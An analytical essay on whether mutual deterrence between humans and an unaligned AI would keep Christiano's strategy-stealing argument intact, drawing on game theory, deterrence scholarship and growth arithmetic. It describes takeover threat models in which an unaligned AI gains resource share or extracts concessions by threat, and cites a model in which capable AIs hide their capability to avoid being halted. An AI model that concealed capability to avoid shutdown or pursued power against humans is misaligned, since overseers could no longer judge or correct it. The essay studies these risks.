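# Does mutual deterrence fix resource shares or only prevent open conflict?

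## What does the strategy-stealing argument ask of deterrence?

The strategy-stealing argument in AI safety concerns who will influence the long-run future once powerful AI systems exist. Suppose humans hold most of the world's resources and have AI systems that work faithfully for them, while an AI system with its own goals holds a small share. Humans could use any strategy that system uses to gain influence, and on a larger scale, so they should end up with roughly the share they began with. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve want), set out the argument in 2019 and listed eleven ways it could fail.

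Some of the eleven involve destruction. An AI system that needs neither food nor clean air can threaten people who need both, and they may have no equivalent threat. Mutual deterrence is an obvious candidate for repairing the argument. Under mutual deterrence, each side refrains from attack because the other could retaliate and do unacceptable damage. The standard example is the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. If humans and a hostile AI deterred each other, neither would attack, and the argument might hold as before. It might still fail, because its conclusion is about each side's share of resources and deterrence is about attacks. How much of the argument deterrence repairs depends on which premises the argument uses and which of them an attack would break.

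### Christiano's case

Here, an unaligned AI is one that pursues long-run goals humans do not share, such as filling the universe with paperclips. An aligned AI acts on behalf of humans and leaves them in control of what it gains.

Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving purposes humans like, in expectation (averaged over the ways things could turn out). To support this hope, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, the AI is in the same position as every other group, so its expected share is 1% of the total.

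The argument depends on that "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a counterpart that would gain them about as much. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in games like noughts and crosses cannot have a guaranteed win. Both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could open anywhere and then follow it too, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible. The name is a bit misleading, because the strategy is hypothetical and nobody steals anything. Christiano likewise pictures an aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its plan, and finding one just as good, rather than spying on the unaligned AI and repeating its moves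 a step late.

The plan must yield flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose holders can decide later how to use them. Christiano adds this qualification because an AI that wants paperclips already knows what it wants, while humans, he thinks, do not yet know what they want in the long run and need time to work it out. If the AI's best plan produced only paperclips, copying it would be useless to humans. The AI's plans for its own end must therefore translate into plans for general-purpose power, and humans with aligned AI must be able to carry out the translated plans as well as the AI carries out the originals.

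Copying a strategy looks easy for ordinary accumulation. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one, with the profits going to a different account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Favouring people who share one's values works only if those values are common enough, so a majority can copy this plan from a minority but not vice versa. Christiano also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. A group with different values has no equivalent manoeuvre under those rules, and its best hope is to keep open the option of a different parliament.

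Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption. He treats it as a plausible default, an approximation worth reasoning from while looking for cases where it fails. One reviewer praised the essay but was puzzled that Christiano still thought the assumption mostly true at the end, since his list of such cases had persuaded the reviewer that it was mostly false.

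### Taylor's theorem

The step from "a hundred equal competitors" to "a hundredth each" comes from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, who proved a version of it for what she calls unit-sum games. In such a game, *n* players each choose an action from the same set. Each player then receives a share of a prize, which depends on everyone's actions and on *X*, a fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to exactly 1. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares, while everyone else's share stays the same.

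Players can form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions. Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. For any policies the other players adopt, the coalition has a policy that wins it at least $(k-1)/k$ of the prize in expectation, whatever *X* turns out to be.

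The proof treats all the outsiders as one rival coalition, which has at most $1/k$ of the players. The large coalition splits into $k-1$ groups of the rival's size, and any leftover players can do as they like. Each group independently draws its joint action from the rival's own distribution. Because the game is symmetric, the rival and the $k-1$ groups all have the same expected share. These $k$ equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the rival expects at most $1/k$ and the large coalition expects the rest.

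Christiano's numbers are the case $k = 100$. Suppose there are 1,005 players, ten of them unaligned. The 995 humans form 99 groups of ten, with five people left over. If each group of ten, including the unaligned one, expects a share $s$, then $100s$ plus the share of the remaining five equals 1. That last share can't be negative, so $s$ is at most 0.01. The unaligned ten therefore expect at most 1%, and the humans at least 99%.

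The humans need little organisation for this. Each group of ten has to act together as well as the rival ten do, but the 99 groups never have to confer, and the proof requires their random draws to be independent. They also don't need good guesses about *X*, because copying the rival's policy also copies any useful guesses built into it. This was Taylor's reason for wanting the theorem.

Only a large coalition gets the guarantee. Taylor's first theorem uses a game in which every player names one of many options and those who named the most popular one share the prize. A majority that picks an option at random and votes as a bloc takes almost everything, because outsiders get a share only if they happen to name the same option. So in general a minority is guaranteed nothing, and humans would lose the guarantee if an unaligned AI held more than half of the total resources.

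Strict proportionality, in which 60% of the players could always secure 60% of the prize, does not hold. A reader of Taylor's proof gave a counterexample in which five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and those who chose the rarer colour split the takings equally. Two allies choose one red and one blue, and their three opponents cannot win even though they see this before choosing. If the opponents choose two blues and a red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players collect 1.5 each, so the allies gain 0.5 and the opponents lose 0.5. The opponents do worse if they all choose one colour. Rescaling the payoffs so that they are never negative and add up to 1 turns the 0.5 gain and loss into exactly half the prize for each side. The theorem guarantees a coalition of three-fifths that half (the case $k = 2$) and no more.

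Larger versions of the colour game meet the theorem's bound exactly for every *k*, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. The gap hardly matters for Christiano's purposes, because a coalition with from 99/100 up to 100/101 of the players may have to settle for 99%, losing less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But in a 60 to 40 split, the majority can lose a sixth of what it started with through the same effect.

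### What the proof takes for granted

The first premise is that the players divide a fixed total and nobody destroys any of it, as in a unit-sum game. Christiano argues that the long-run future comes close to this, because what is physically achievable depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet touch. Faster space colonisation would reach more of them, but human decisions shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Present decisions therefore mostly determine how much weight each set of preferences gets. The exception he names is extinction.

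Another reader built a small game in which the strategy-stealing argument fails even though both players have the same moves. Players A and B take turns at a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 40% chance that both lose and a 60% chance that the presser wins. A player may also pass, or surrender, which gives the other player the win. If both pass, each wins with probability one half. Each player values its own victory at 3 and joint ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

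On its turn, B prefers pressing (0.6 × 3 = 1.8) to passing (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). A moves first and can foresee this. If A passes, B will press, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins outright without pressing the button. The players differ only in how much they would lose from ruin, and that difference has no effect in a game where ruin is impossible.

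The second premise, symmetry, is that groups of equal size have equal options and that equal options bring equal results. Most of the eleven failures Christiano lists are violations of this premise. The one he considers most important is alignment. If people can build smart AI systems but cannot aim them, building a very smart AI works well only for those who happen to share its goals. Institutions pose a milder version of the problem, since organisations that chase easily measured results may be easier to build than ones that serve subtler values. Values also drift from one generation to the next, which he calls the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically, though he worries about it much less than about other kinds of drift.

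Humans are also physically fragile, and someone can talk them out of their goals, which is a serious liability for an AI whose goal is "whatever this person wants". Some ideologies are more persuasive than others, and holders of simple goals may find it easier to coordinate. People want to spend some of their resources now, while an unaligned AI might save nearly everything. Humans may also find the winning method abhorrent. A reader's example was a way of gathering resources that relies on huge numbers of suffering computer programs.

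Nine of the entries break symmetry. The other two, bargaining and recklessness, break the fixed total. A small minority might threaten to destroy the universe unless it gets an even split, and an agent that does not mind the world's destruction can take profitable gambles that careful agents decline. Christiano is unsure how severe the bargaining problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal. He therefore doubts both premises, and he places the most important failure, alignment, under symmetry.

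The third premise is that the majority can know the rival's strategy and copy it. Taylor's large coalition chooses its policy given the rival's. She was uneasy about this because a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and because the right move in real life depends on one's situation, so humans would have to copy the rival's method of turning a situation into a plan. She left open how anyone could infer that method from a rival's conduct. Christiano's point that humans can repeat the rival's search for a strategy instead of its moves removes some of the need for spying, but it gives them no way to learn that a rival exists or how large it is.

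*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a highly capable AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing, and $\eta$ the probability that an evaluation detects concealment. If the AI loses less than $(1-\eta)V$ by hiding, then all highly capable AIs hide their capability in every equilibrium where players don't randomise. With a one-in-five chance of detection, for example, hiding is worthwhile unless the AI loses more than 80% of *V* by it. Aligned AIs hide too if they value continuing, so humans can't tell from concealment which systems are dangerous. This result is theoretical, and it depends on AIs knowing that humans will halt any system that looks too capable. But it matters as much for deterring a rival as for copying its strategy, because both require noticing the rival.

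### What deterrence could put back

Strategists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make a rival do something or stop something it is already doing. A rival told not to cross a border can comply by staying put, while a rival told to withdraw by Friday has to act visibly and on a deadline. Mutual deterrence consists of two deterrent threats, each meant to prevent an attack that has not happened.

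Deterrence can answer one objection to the strategy-stealing assumption. A reader compared the assumption to a duel between two equally quick gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy the other. If the other's strategy is to shoot first, the copier is shot before he can copy it. Others replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start, not that one side imitates the other after a delay. That is correct but not very reassuring, since an AI with 1% of the world's resources would not need the other 99% beforehand if it could win by a surprise strike. But if the side that is struck can always retaliate, striking first gains nothing. The contest then returns to slower ways of getting ahead, where the assumption is more likely to hold.

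Even so, this repair does not fully restore the conditions of Taylor's theorem, in which the shares add up to 1 for every combination of actions, including those nobody ever chooses. Under mutual deterrence, destructive actions remain available but go unused because each side fears retaliation. At best, both sides behave as they would in a game without the option to attack, and only if neither can use the threat of attack to extract a concession, as B did with the button. Mutual deterrence also stops humans with a 99% majority from shutting down the unaligned AI, which they might otherwise do.

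Then there is the matter of what deterrence protects. Three quantities are easy to run together here:

- A side's holdings are what it has now in absolute terms: territory, factories, computers, energy.
- Its share is its holdings as a fraction of everyone's.
- Its growth rate is how fast its holdings increase, and the difference between two sides' growth rates is the growth gap.

Suppose humans hold 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1. If both double their holdings, the human share stays at 99%. If the humans double theirs while the AI quadruples its own, the humans have 198 units to the AI's 4, and their share falls to about 98% even though nobody has attacked them. Christiano's hope is about the humans' share, whereas a threat to retaliate against attack seems at first sight to protect their holdings.

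In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems that match the two premises fairly well. The first, which he calls negative-sum dynamics, is competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Rivals in an arms race, for example, would all prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. The remedy is to coordinate through credible and stable commitments, which no participant wants to see fail. The second problem is the failure of strategy-stealing proper, in which competition puts good values at a disadvantage even though nobody is wasting anything. Coordination helps much less here, because the side with the advantage has no reason to give it up. Carlsmith says the classic answer is to prevent or constrain the competition itself, a remedy he finds frightening in its own right.

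A war between two sides that can ruin each other is a clear case of the first problem, so it is reasonable to expect deterrence to help there. But the arsenals it requires are among Carlsmith's examples of waste. Their upkeep reduces total resources, and it changes the shares only if one side has to spend a larger fraction of its wealth, as humans would if their bodies cost more to protect than server halls do. It is much less clear what deterrence could do about the second problem, where one side pulls ahead by peaceful means.

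*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* illustrates that second problem. It assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A misaligned variant that keeps its resources for its own goal therefore grows faster than an aligned one that hands part of them to humans. Under that assumption, the paper derives that the human share falls to a baseline level or below if even one AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, without any attack. This doesn't settle Christiano's case, because an aligned AI could in principle hold resources in trust for humans and reinvest all of them, growing as fast as its rival. Symmetry between the two depends on whether the aligned AI would do this and whether humans would let it.

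Deterrence may well restore the first premise, that nobody destroys part of the total, at least where each side knows the other is there and can strike back. But the 99% also depends on the second premise, that a group of humans as rich as the AI can grow as fast as the AI does without doing anything that the threat of retaliation would deter. Does deterrence restore that premise too, or does it only prevent open conflict while the shares change?

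## Which gains can a threat of retaliation stop?

A rival can raise its share of resources in five ways. It can destroy what others hold, seize it, take it in pieces too small to fight over, claim resources that nobody holds yet, or grow faster than everyone else. A threat of retaliation could plausibly stop some of these gains but would work very poorly against others.

### What a threat needs in order to work

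A threat of retaliation works by changing what a rival expects to happen after it acts. The victim must therefore be able to see the act and identify who did it. The rival must know in advance which acts will bring a reprisal. And the act must harm the victim enough to make a reprisal believable, because under mutual deterrence a reprisal also hurts the side that carries it out.

Believability is usually the hardest of these to get, and Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, gave it most of his attention in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the troops would defend France. He took the national border as a rough dividing line. People believe a country will fight for its own territory even if it never says so, but it has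 to work to convince them that it will fight for anything further away.

To deter a rival, the punishment doesn't have to hurt the rival more than it hurts the side making the threat. According to Schelling, Western governments stayed out of Hungary when Soviet troops crushed the 1956 revolution because Hungary wasn't worth the risk, whichever side would have come off worse in a war. A side with 1% of the world's resources could likewise deter a side with 99% if it could do enough damage.

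| Gain | Can the victim see it and trace it? | Does it cross a line known in advance? | Does it cost the victim enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying holdings | Usually, unless the attack is covert | Yes | Yes |
| Seizing holdings | Yes | Yes | Yes at home, less surely for an ally |
| Encroachment | Often, though the author may deny it | Often not | Not in any single step |
| Taking unclaimed resources | Usually | Only if the parties have agreed on one | The victim loses nothing it holds |
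| Growing faster | In part | No | The victim loses nothing it holds |

Deterrence is suited to preventing open destruction and open conquest, at least where the victim's own territory is at stake. The main exception is covert destruction, such as sabotage or an engineered disease whose source nobody can establish.

Claiming empty territory and growing quickly both reduce everyone else's share without taking anything from anyone, so there is no loss to retaliate for. A threat against either would make sense only if someone first set a new limit on what rivals may do. A threat against growth would also have to make the rival stop something it was already doing, which is compellence.

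Encroachment is harder to classify, because the rival does take something and the victim usually knows it.

### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

Strategists call repeated encroachment salami tactics. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have sliced up his domestic rivals like a salami by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party.

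Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child whose parent forbids him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, and before long the parent is asking him not to swim too far out.

Schelling argued that this also works on governments, because nobody can define a commitment in complete detail. Every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, and no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border. A rival can test the threshold by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. If it meets resistance, it can call the incident an accident; otherwise it can repeat the act on a larger scale, with the first incident as a precedent.

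A single slice is a fait accompli. Dan Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018) explains the term with the example of a gunman who wants a rich man's wallet. The gunman can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

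Before the gunman grabs the wallet, the owner only has to deter a theft, and the gunman would have to start any violence. Afterwards, the owner has to compel the gunman to return it and must start any fight himself. Altman concludes that a country able to deter brute force can't assume it will also deter faits accomplis. Maass makes the same point about nuclear threats and connects it with the stability-instability paradox, the idea that the safer two sides are from all-out war, the freer each may feel to start a smaller conflict.

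### When giving way is the better choice

Maass built a small formal model of the defender's decision. A rival's grab takes $i$ units of influence from the defender, which expects to lose a further $x$ to later grabs if it lets this one pass. If the defender retaliates, it loses $r$ and reverses the grab with probability $v$.

If the defender accepts the grab, it loses $i + x$. If it retaliates, it loses $r + (1-v)(i+x)$. Accepting is therefore better whenever

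$$r > v(i + x).$$

Suppose the defender holds 99 units and the rival holds 1. The rival takes one unit a year, and a reprisal would cost the defender 20 units but would certainly recover the unit just taken. If the defender considers each loss separately, then $i = 1$, $x = 0$ and $v = 1$. Since 20 is greater than 1, a reprisal never looks worthwhile, and the defender gives way every year. After 20 years it has lost as much as it would have lost in a reprisal. After 50 years it has 49 units to the rival's 51, so it no longer has the majority that Taylor's theorem requires.

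A reprisal can still be worthwhile for the defender if $x$ is large enough. If it would end the takings for good, it is worth losing 20 units once the defender expects at least 20 more takings. If it has only a one-in-four chance of success, more than 80 units have to be at stake. The rival therefore gains a lot by appearing to want just one unit. Maass gives the example of Hitler, who justified annexing Austria by the principle of national self-determination, which sounded limited and respectable. A rival can also blame the seizure on private citizens.

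These sums are in units, but Christiano's argument is about shares, which changes the answer. Suppose the reprisal destroys 20 of the defender's units, recovers the stolen one and leaves the rival with the single unit it started with. The defender then has 79 of the remaining 80 units, or 98.75%, compared with 98% if it had given way. A defender that cared only about its share would therefore retaliate against the first taking.

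This reason to fight doesn't last. If the defender lets three takings pass, a reprisal against the fourth leaves it with 76 of 80 units, the same 95% share it would have by giving way. After that, giving way is better by either measure. It is also hard to believe that a government would sacrifice a fifth of everything its citizens have, and presumably many of their lives, for three-quarters of a percentage point of share, and the rival would doubt it too.

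Territory and factories also help a side win wars, but the model leaves this out. James Fearon, another political scientist, analysed bargaining in which each concession shifts the military odds. The initially weaker side gradually loses nearly everything if a small transfer of resources shifts the odds a lot. If the odds are less sensitive, concessions lead from almost any starting point to a stable division with a rough balance of power.

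Secure retaliatory forces probably belong to the less sensitive case, since a missile submarine can still fire after its owner has lost a province. If so, deterrence eventually produces stable shares, but not necessarily the ones the two sides started with. It would protect the weaker side from elimination, and in Christiano's scenario the weaker side is the unaligned AI. A rough balance of power would be a very bad result for humans who started with 99%.

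### What states have gained this way

Altman's data suggest that states usually take land by fait accompli. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016. According to Maass, the same research shows that states were roughly nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer parts of states, unlike attempts to conquer whole states, remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had recognised.

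His latest book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's summary of the book (2026), states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small region and try to avoid war. This is roughly what we would expect if the fear of war deters large conquests but not small seizures, although many scholars credit the decline of large conquests to a norm against changing borders by force.

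The targets fit Schelling's account of thresholds. In *Red Lines and Faits Accomplis in Interstate Coercion and Crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Islands are especially safe to take. In a 2018 talk, Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918, and only one, the Falklands, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in the past century.

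A rival can advance a nuclear programme by degrees, just as it can take land by degrees. Altman and Miller examined the lines that governments draw to stop other countries acquiring nuclear weapons, such as a ban on enriching uranium or on testing a bomb, and asked how far a country could advance its programme without crossing each one.

A state that encroaches can also misjudge how much its rival will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake with the United States in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. When Altman gave his talk, nuclear powers had fought each other twice, over Zhenbao Island in 1969 and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, and he used both to show why faits accomplis matter. In *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a reviewer for South Asian Voices disputed Altman's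 related claim that rivals in a crisis manoeuvre for gains while trying not to use force first, arguing that India and Pakistan use force whenever they see an opportunity.

More important for this question, the gains have been small. The Economist reported that, by Altman's figures, violent bids for territory have fallen from roughly one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of the land largely can't explain the seizures since 1945. They think states often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that ambitious military officers play a large part.

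So encroachment on land has been frequent but has changed resource shares little. This is only partly reassuring, because a rival that wanted resources would choose different targets from an officer seeking promotion. The logic of the 99-unit example also holds when the slices have value.

### Making a small loss worth a response

Defenders have several ways to respond, and each changes a different number in the example.

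To protect its reputation, a defender can treat each taking as a test of how it will respond to the next one. This raises $x$, the future loss it hopes to prevent. It doesn't have to respond every time. Schelling suggested that a country whose commitments are vague may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, like someone who can't afford a reliable trip-wire and sets a booby trap at random.

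The chance of reprisal needed to deter a rival can be quite low. Suppose the rival has built up 20 units and would lose all of them in a reprisal. If it considers only the next unit, it stands to gain 1 and lose 20, so a 5% chance of reprisal is enough to stop it. When it had only 1 unit to lose, the chance would have had to be over 50%. A rival with little to lose is therefore the hardest to deter, and by the time the threat works well, the defender has already lost a fifth of its holdings.

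If the threat fails, somebody has to carry out the unreasonable reprisal and lose 20 units over a single unit. Schelling doubted that a government that needs to look responsible could keep appearing impetuous forever.

**Small reprisals.** A defender can instead reduce $r$ by responding on a smaller scale. If a response uses half a unit and has a better than even chance of reversing a one-unit loss, it is worthwhile in any year, even if the defender ignores later years.

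In Schelling's example, from June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, which it did. But France depended completely on American supplies, and few rivals are that dependent on their opponents.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and kept it, although Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, estimated that Western sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected less economic damage than Russia suffered, since the price of oil also fell. The severity of a punishment deters a rival only if the rival expects it. A defender can also retaliate by seizing territory in return. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the disputed Senkaku Islands,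 Japan might occupy the smaller ones that remained empty. Such exchanges can preserve the shares if the defender can take something of similar value.

**Automatic commitments.** A defender can also commit itself by removing its option to back down. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to the small island of Quemoy. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so an attack would have forced them to fight and probably forced the United States to help. A commitment like this can threaten damage far greater than the value of what it protects, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

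Altman thinks trip-wires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and cites West Berlin as a precedent. He also warns that placing one can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli. A trip-wire must be put in a definite place, so it is better suited to protecting a city or an island than to preventing a gradual loss of markets or influence. It also brings back the problem of where to set the threshold. If a few drunken soldiers can trigger it, it is very dangerous, but if a crossing that small doesn't trigger it, a rival can send a few more soldiers.

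Maass prefers blocking a grab before it happens to threatening retaliation. He recommends fortifying likely targets and keeping enough forces nearby to prevent a quick victory, along with a range of punishments that are easier to carry out. NATO did something like this in 2016, when it decided to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. Maass admits that salami tactics tend to target places where the defender may not care enough to do this.

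### Does secure retaliation end the competition?

The 99-unit example assumes that the rival wants another unit every year. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, it may have little reason to want one. Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, two of the theory's best-known advocates, held that a secure ability to retaliate protects the status quo and removes the main reasons to compete for power.

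On this view, states seek territory, allies and superior weapons largely because they fear attack. A state with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike has much less to fear, since any attacker would be destroyed in return. Neither side can win a war between two such states, so extra territory or a larger arsenal adds little to the safety of either. The best evidence for this view is that great powers have fought no major war with each other in the nuclear age.

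Keir Lieber and Daryl Press disagree with the theory of the nuclear revolution in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They accept that nuclear weapons are the best deterrent available, but ask why nuclear powers kept arming, making alliances and contesting strategic territory as states always had. They think leaders had good reasons, which Vieluf (2021) sets out chapter by chapter in a review of the book. Advocates of the theory have tended to blame foolish or illogical leaders instead.

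One reason is that a stalemate is hard to reach. Lieber and Press consider several answers to how many weapons are enough, from the mere existence of an arsenal to the assured destruction of the enemy, and reject all but the last, according to Mary Yelnicker's review of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* for Air University Press. A stalemate may also be temporary. States protect their weapons by hardening, hiding and multiplying them, but better accuracy, sensors and data processing help an enemy find and destroy them. States therefore have reason to keep racing, either to escape the stalemate or to stop the other side from escaping it.

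Lieber and Press also argue that a stalemate doesn't reliably deter conventional attacks, which makes allies hard to protect. An enemy may doubt that a country would retaliate for an attack on an ally if doing so would be suicidal. The best evidence is the Cold War, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both spent enormous sums every year on conventional forces.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, offers a formal explanation of that spending. He assumes that neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over the disputed territory, but that a conventional war could become nuclear by accident, and is more likely to do so the longer it lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer. If $p$ is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

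$$\frac{n}{n + \dfrac{\alpha}{p(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear and $\alpha$ sets how quickly conventional fighting ends. With $n$ and $\alpha$ equal, an even contest ends in a nuclear exchange one time in five. A war that the defender has a 90% chance of winning does so about one time in twelve.

Nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, so it can discourage a challenger and allow the defender to keep fewer troops. It can also discourage the defender from responding, in which case the defender needs more troops before it is willing to fight. Schram concludes, contrary to Waltz, that credibility remains a problem in protecting allies. He also finds that nuclear risk can reward quick and decisive action, which he uses to explain the force of the Soviet response in Hungary in 1956.

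On this evidence, Jervis and Waltz seem right about major war between the great powers, though Vieluf attributes much of the world's escape from nuclear catastrophe to luck. They seem wrong about competition, at least in expecting governments to see it as pointless. It is harder to say whether the competition made anyone safer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

If Jervis and Waltz are right, a state that can destroy any attacker is as safe with 40% of the world's resources as with 60%, so it needn't fight to gain more or to prevent a modest loss. This would keep shares steady only if every side wanted resources mainly for security. Christiano's unaligned AI wants them for something else, such as making paperclips, so being safe from attack wouldn't reduce how much it wants.

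If Lieber and Press are right, even rivals that want only security have reason to keep competing for territory, allies and better technology, so resource shares can still shift during a stalemate. A side that fell far enough behind might also lose its ability to retaliate, which would leave its remaining holdings open to attack.

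## How do shares change when nobody attacks?

Shares change whenever one side grows faster than the other. Suppose humans start with holdings $H_0$ and grow at a steady rate $h$, while the unaligned AI starts with $A_0$ and grows at a steady rate $a$. After $t$ years,

$$\frac{H(t)}{A(t)} = \frac{H_0}{A_0}\,e^{-(a-h)t}.$$

The ratio of AI to human resources depends on its starting value, the growth gap $a-h$ and the time elapsed, but not on the overall level of growth. If the AI's resources grow at 3% a year and humans' at 2%, the ratio rises exactly as quickly as it would at 53% and 52%.

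If humans start with 99% of resources and the other side with 1%, the two sides reach parity when $e^{(a-h)t} = 99$, which takes $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ divided by the gap in growth rates. That is about 460 years with a gap of one percentage point and about 46 with a gap of ten. The loss is hard to notice at first. With the ten-point gap, humans still have 97% after ten years and 91% after 23, but they fall to 50% by year 46 and 9% by year 69. They may also be getting richer the whole time. If their resources grow at 2% a year, they hold two and a half times as much in year 46 as at the start.

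The formula has no term for a deterrent, so it applies as written if the threat of retaliation works perfectly and nobody attacks, seizes resources or encroaches. A deterrent can change the result only by changing a growth rate. Suppose the two sides would otherwise grow equally fast, but maintaining the human arsenal lowers human growth by one percentage point without slowing the AI's. The deterrent itself would then bring the two sides to parity in 460 years.

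So the 99% is safe under deterrence only if the growth gap is close to zero. Christiano's own list of failures includes a likely cause of such a gap.

### Spending now and saving for later

The eleventh failure on that list is that people want to use some of their resources now. Suppose they devote only a tenth to the long run, while the unaligned AI devotes everything. Humans then have 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and the AI's share of the resources aimed at the future rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for the AI and thinks the basic logic of strategy-stealing still holds.

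Whether he is right depends on what happens to human spending as humans get richer. Let both sides earn the same return $r$ on whatever they invest, and let humans spend nine-tenths of their income in the first year. If they go on spending that same amount every year, their holdings are

$$H(t) = 0.9H_0 + 0.1H_0\,e^{rt}.$$

It is as if they had put 89.1 units into a fund that pays for consumption for ever, and invested the other 9.9 exactly as the AI invests its one. This is the one-time advantage. But if they go on spending nine-tenths of their income every year, including the income from new wealth, then

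$$H(t) = H_0\,e^{0.1rt},$$

and the growth gap is $0.9r$ for as long as they keep it up. With a return of 5% a year, the human share goes as follows.

| Years | Spending stays at the first year's amount | Spending stays at nine-tenths of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 100 | 91% | 52% |
| 200 | 91% | 1% |

In the first column, the share falls to just under 91% and stays there. But after 200 years, these people would own over two thousand times what they started with while spending no more than their ancestors did at the start. That takes a lot of restraint, though the gap would also close if spending grew much more slowly than income.

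Present habits don't settle which column to expect. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, but he attributes this largely to a shortage of workers. There is little point in building factories that nobody can staff, and robots would remove that obstacle. The usual economic model of saving, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, predicts a much milder version of the second column. When the return on investment is steady and people discount the future only a little, the model's planner reinvests a constant fraction of income, roughly $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Binder's earlier series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cites estimates of $\eta$ between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. People with that average $\eta$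 would reinvest about 74% of their income. Against an AI that reinvests everything at a 5% return, they would lose their majority in about 350 years.

The advantage is one-time if humans make a single allocation and stick to it, but it compounds if they decide each year what fraction to spend, which seems closer to how people behave.

### Faster economies, faster divergence

A saving gap matters more when returns are high, because it is a fraction of the return. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to work out how high returns could get. He assumes that AI and robots can do all human work and that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast the stock of machines and factories could reproduce itself. John von Neumann had shown how to use such data to calculate the fastest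 growth an economy can sustain when it reinvests all its output.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that production could double roughly every year. The first part of the series calculates a growth rate of 0.59 a year with factories running around the clock, after allowing for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining, and the time it takes to build things. Ramsey-style saving lowers this to 0.32. A later part, which lets production methods change, puts the maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, so output would double in four to eight months.

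In Binder's example, two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. The same gap in growth rates would raise an unaligned AI's share from 1% to half in eleven and a half years. At his later, faster estimates, this would take between five and nine years.

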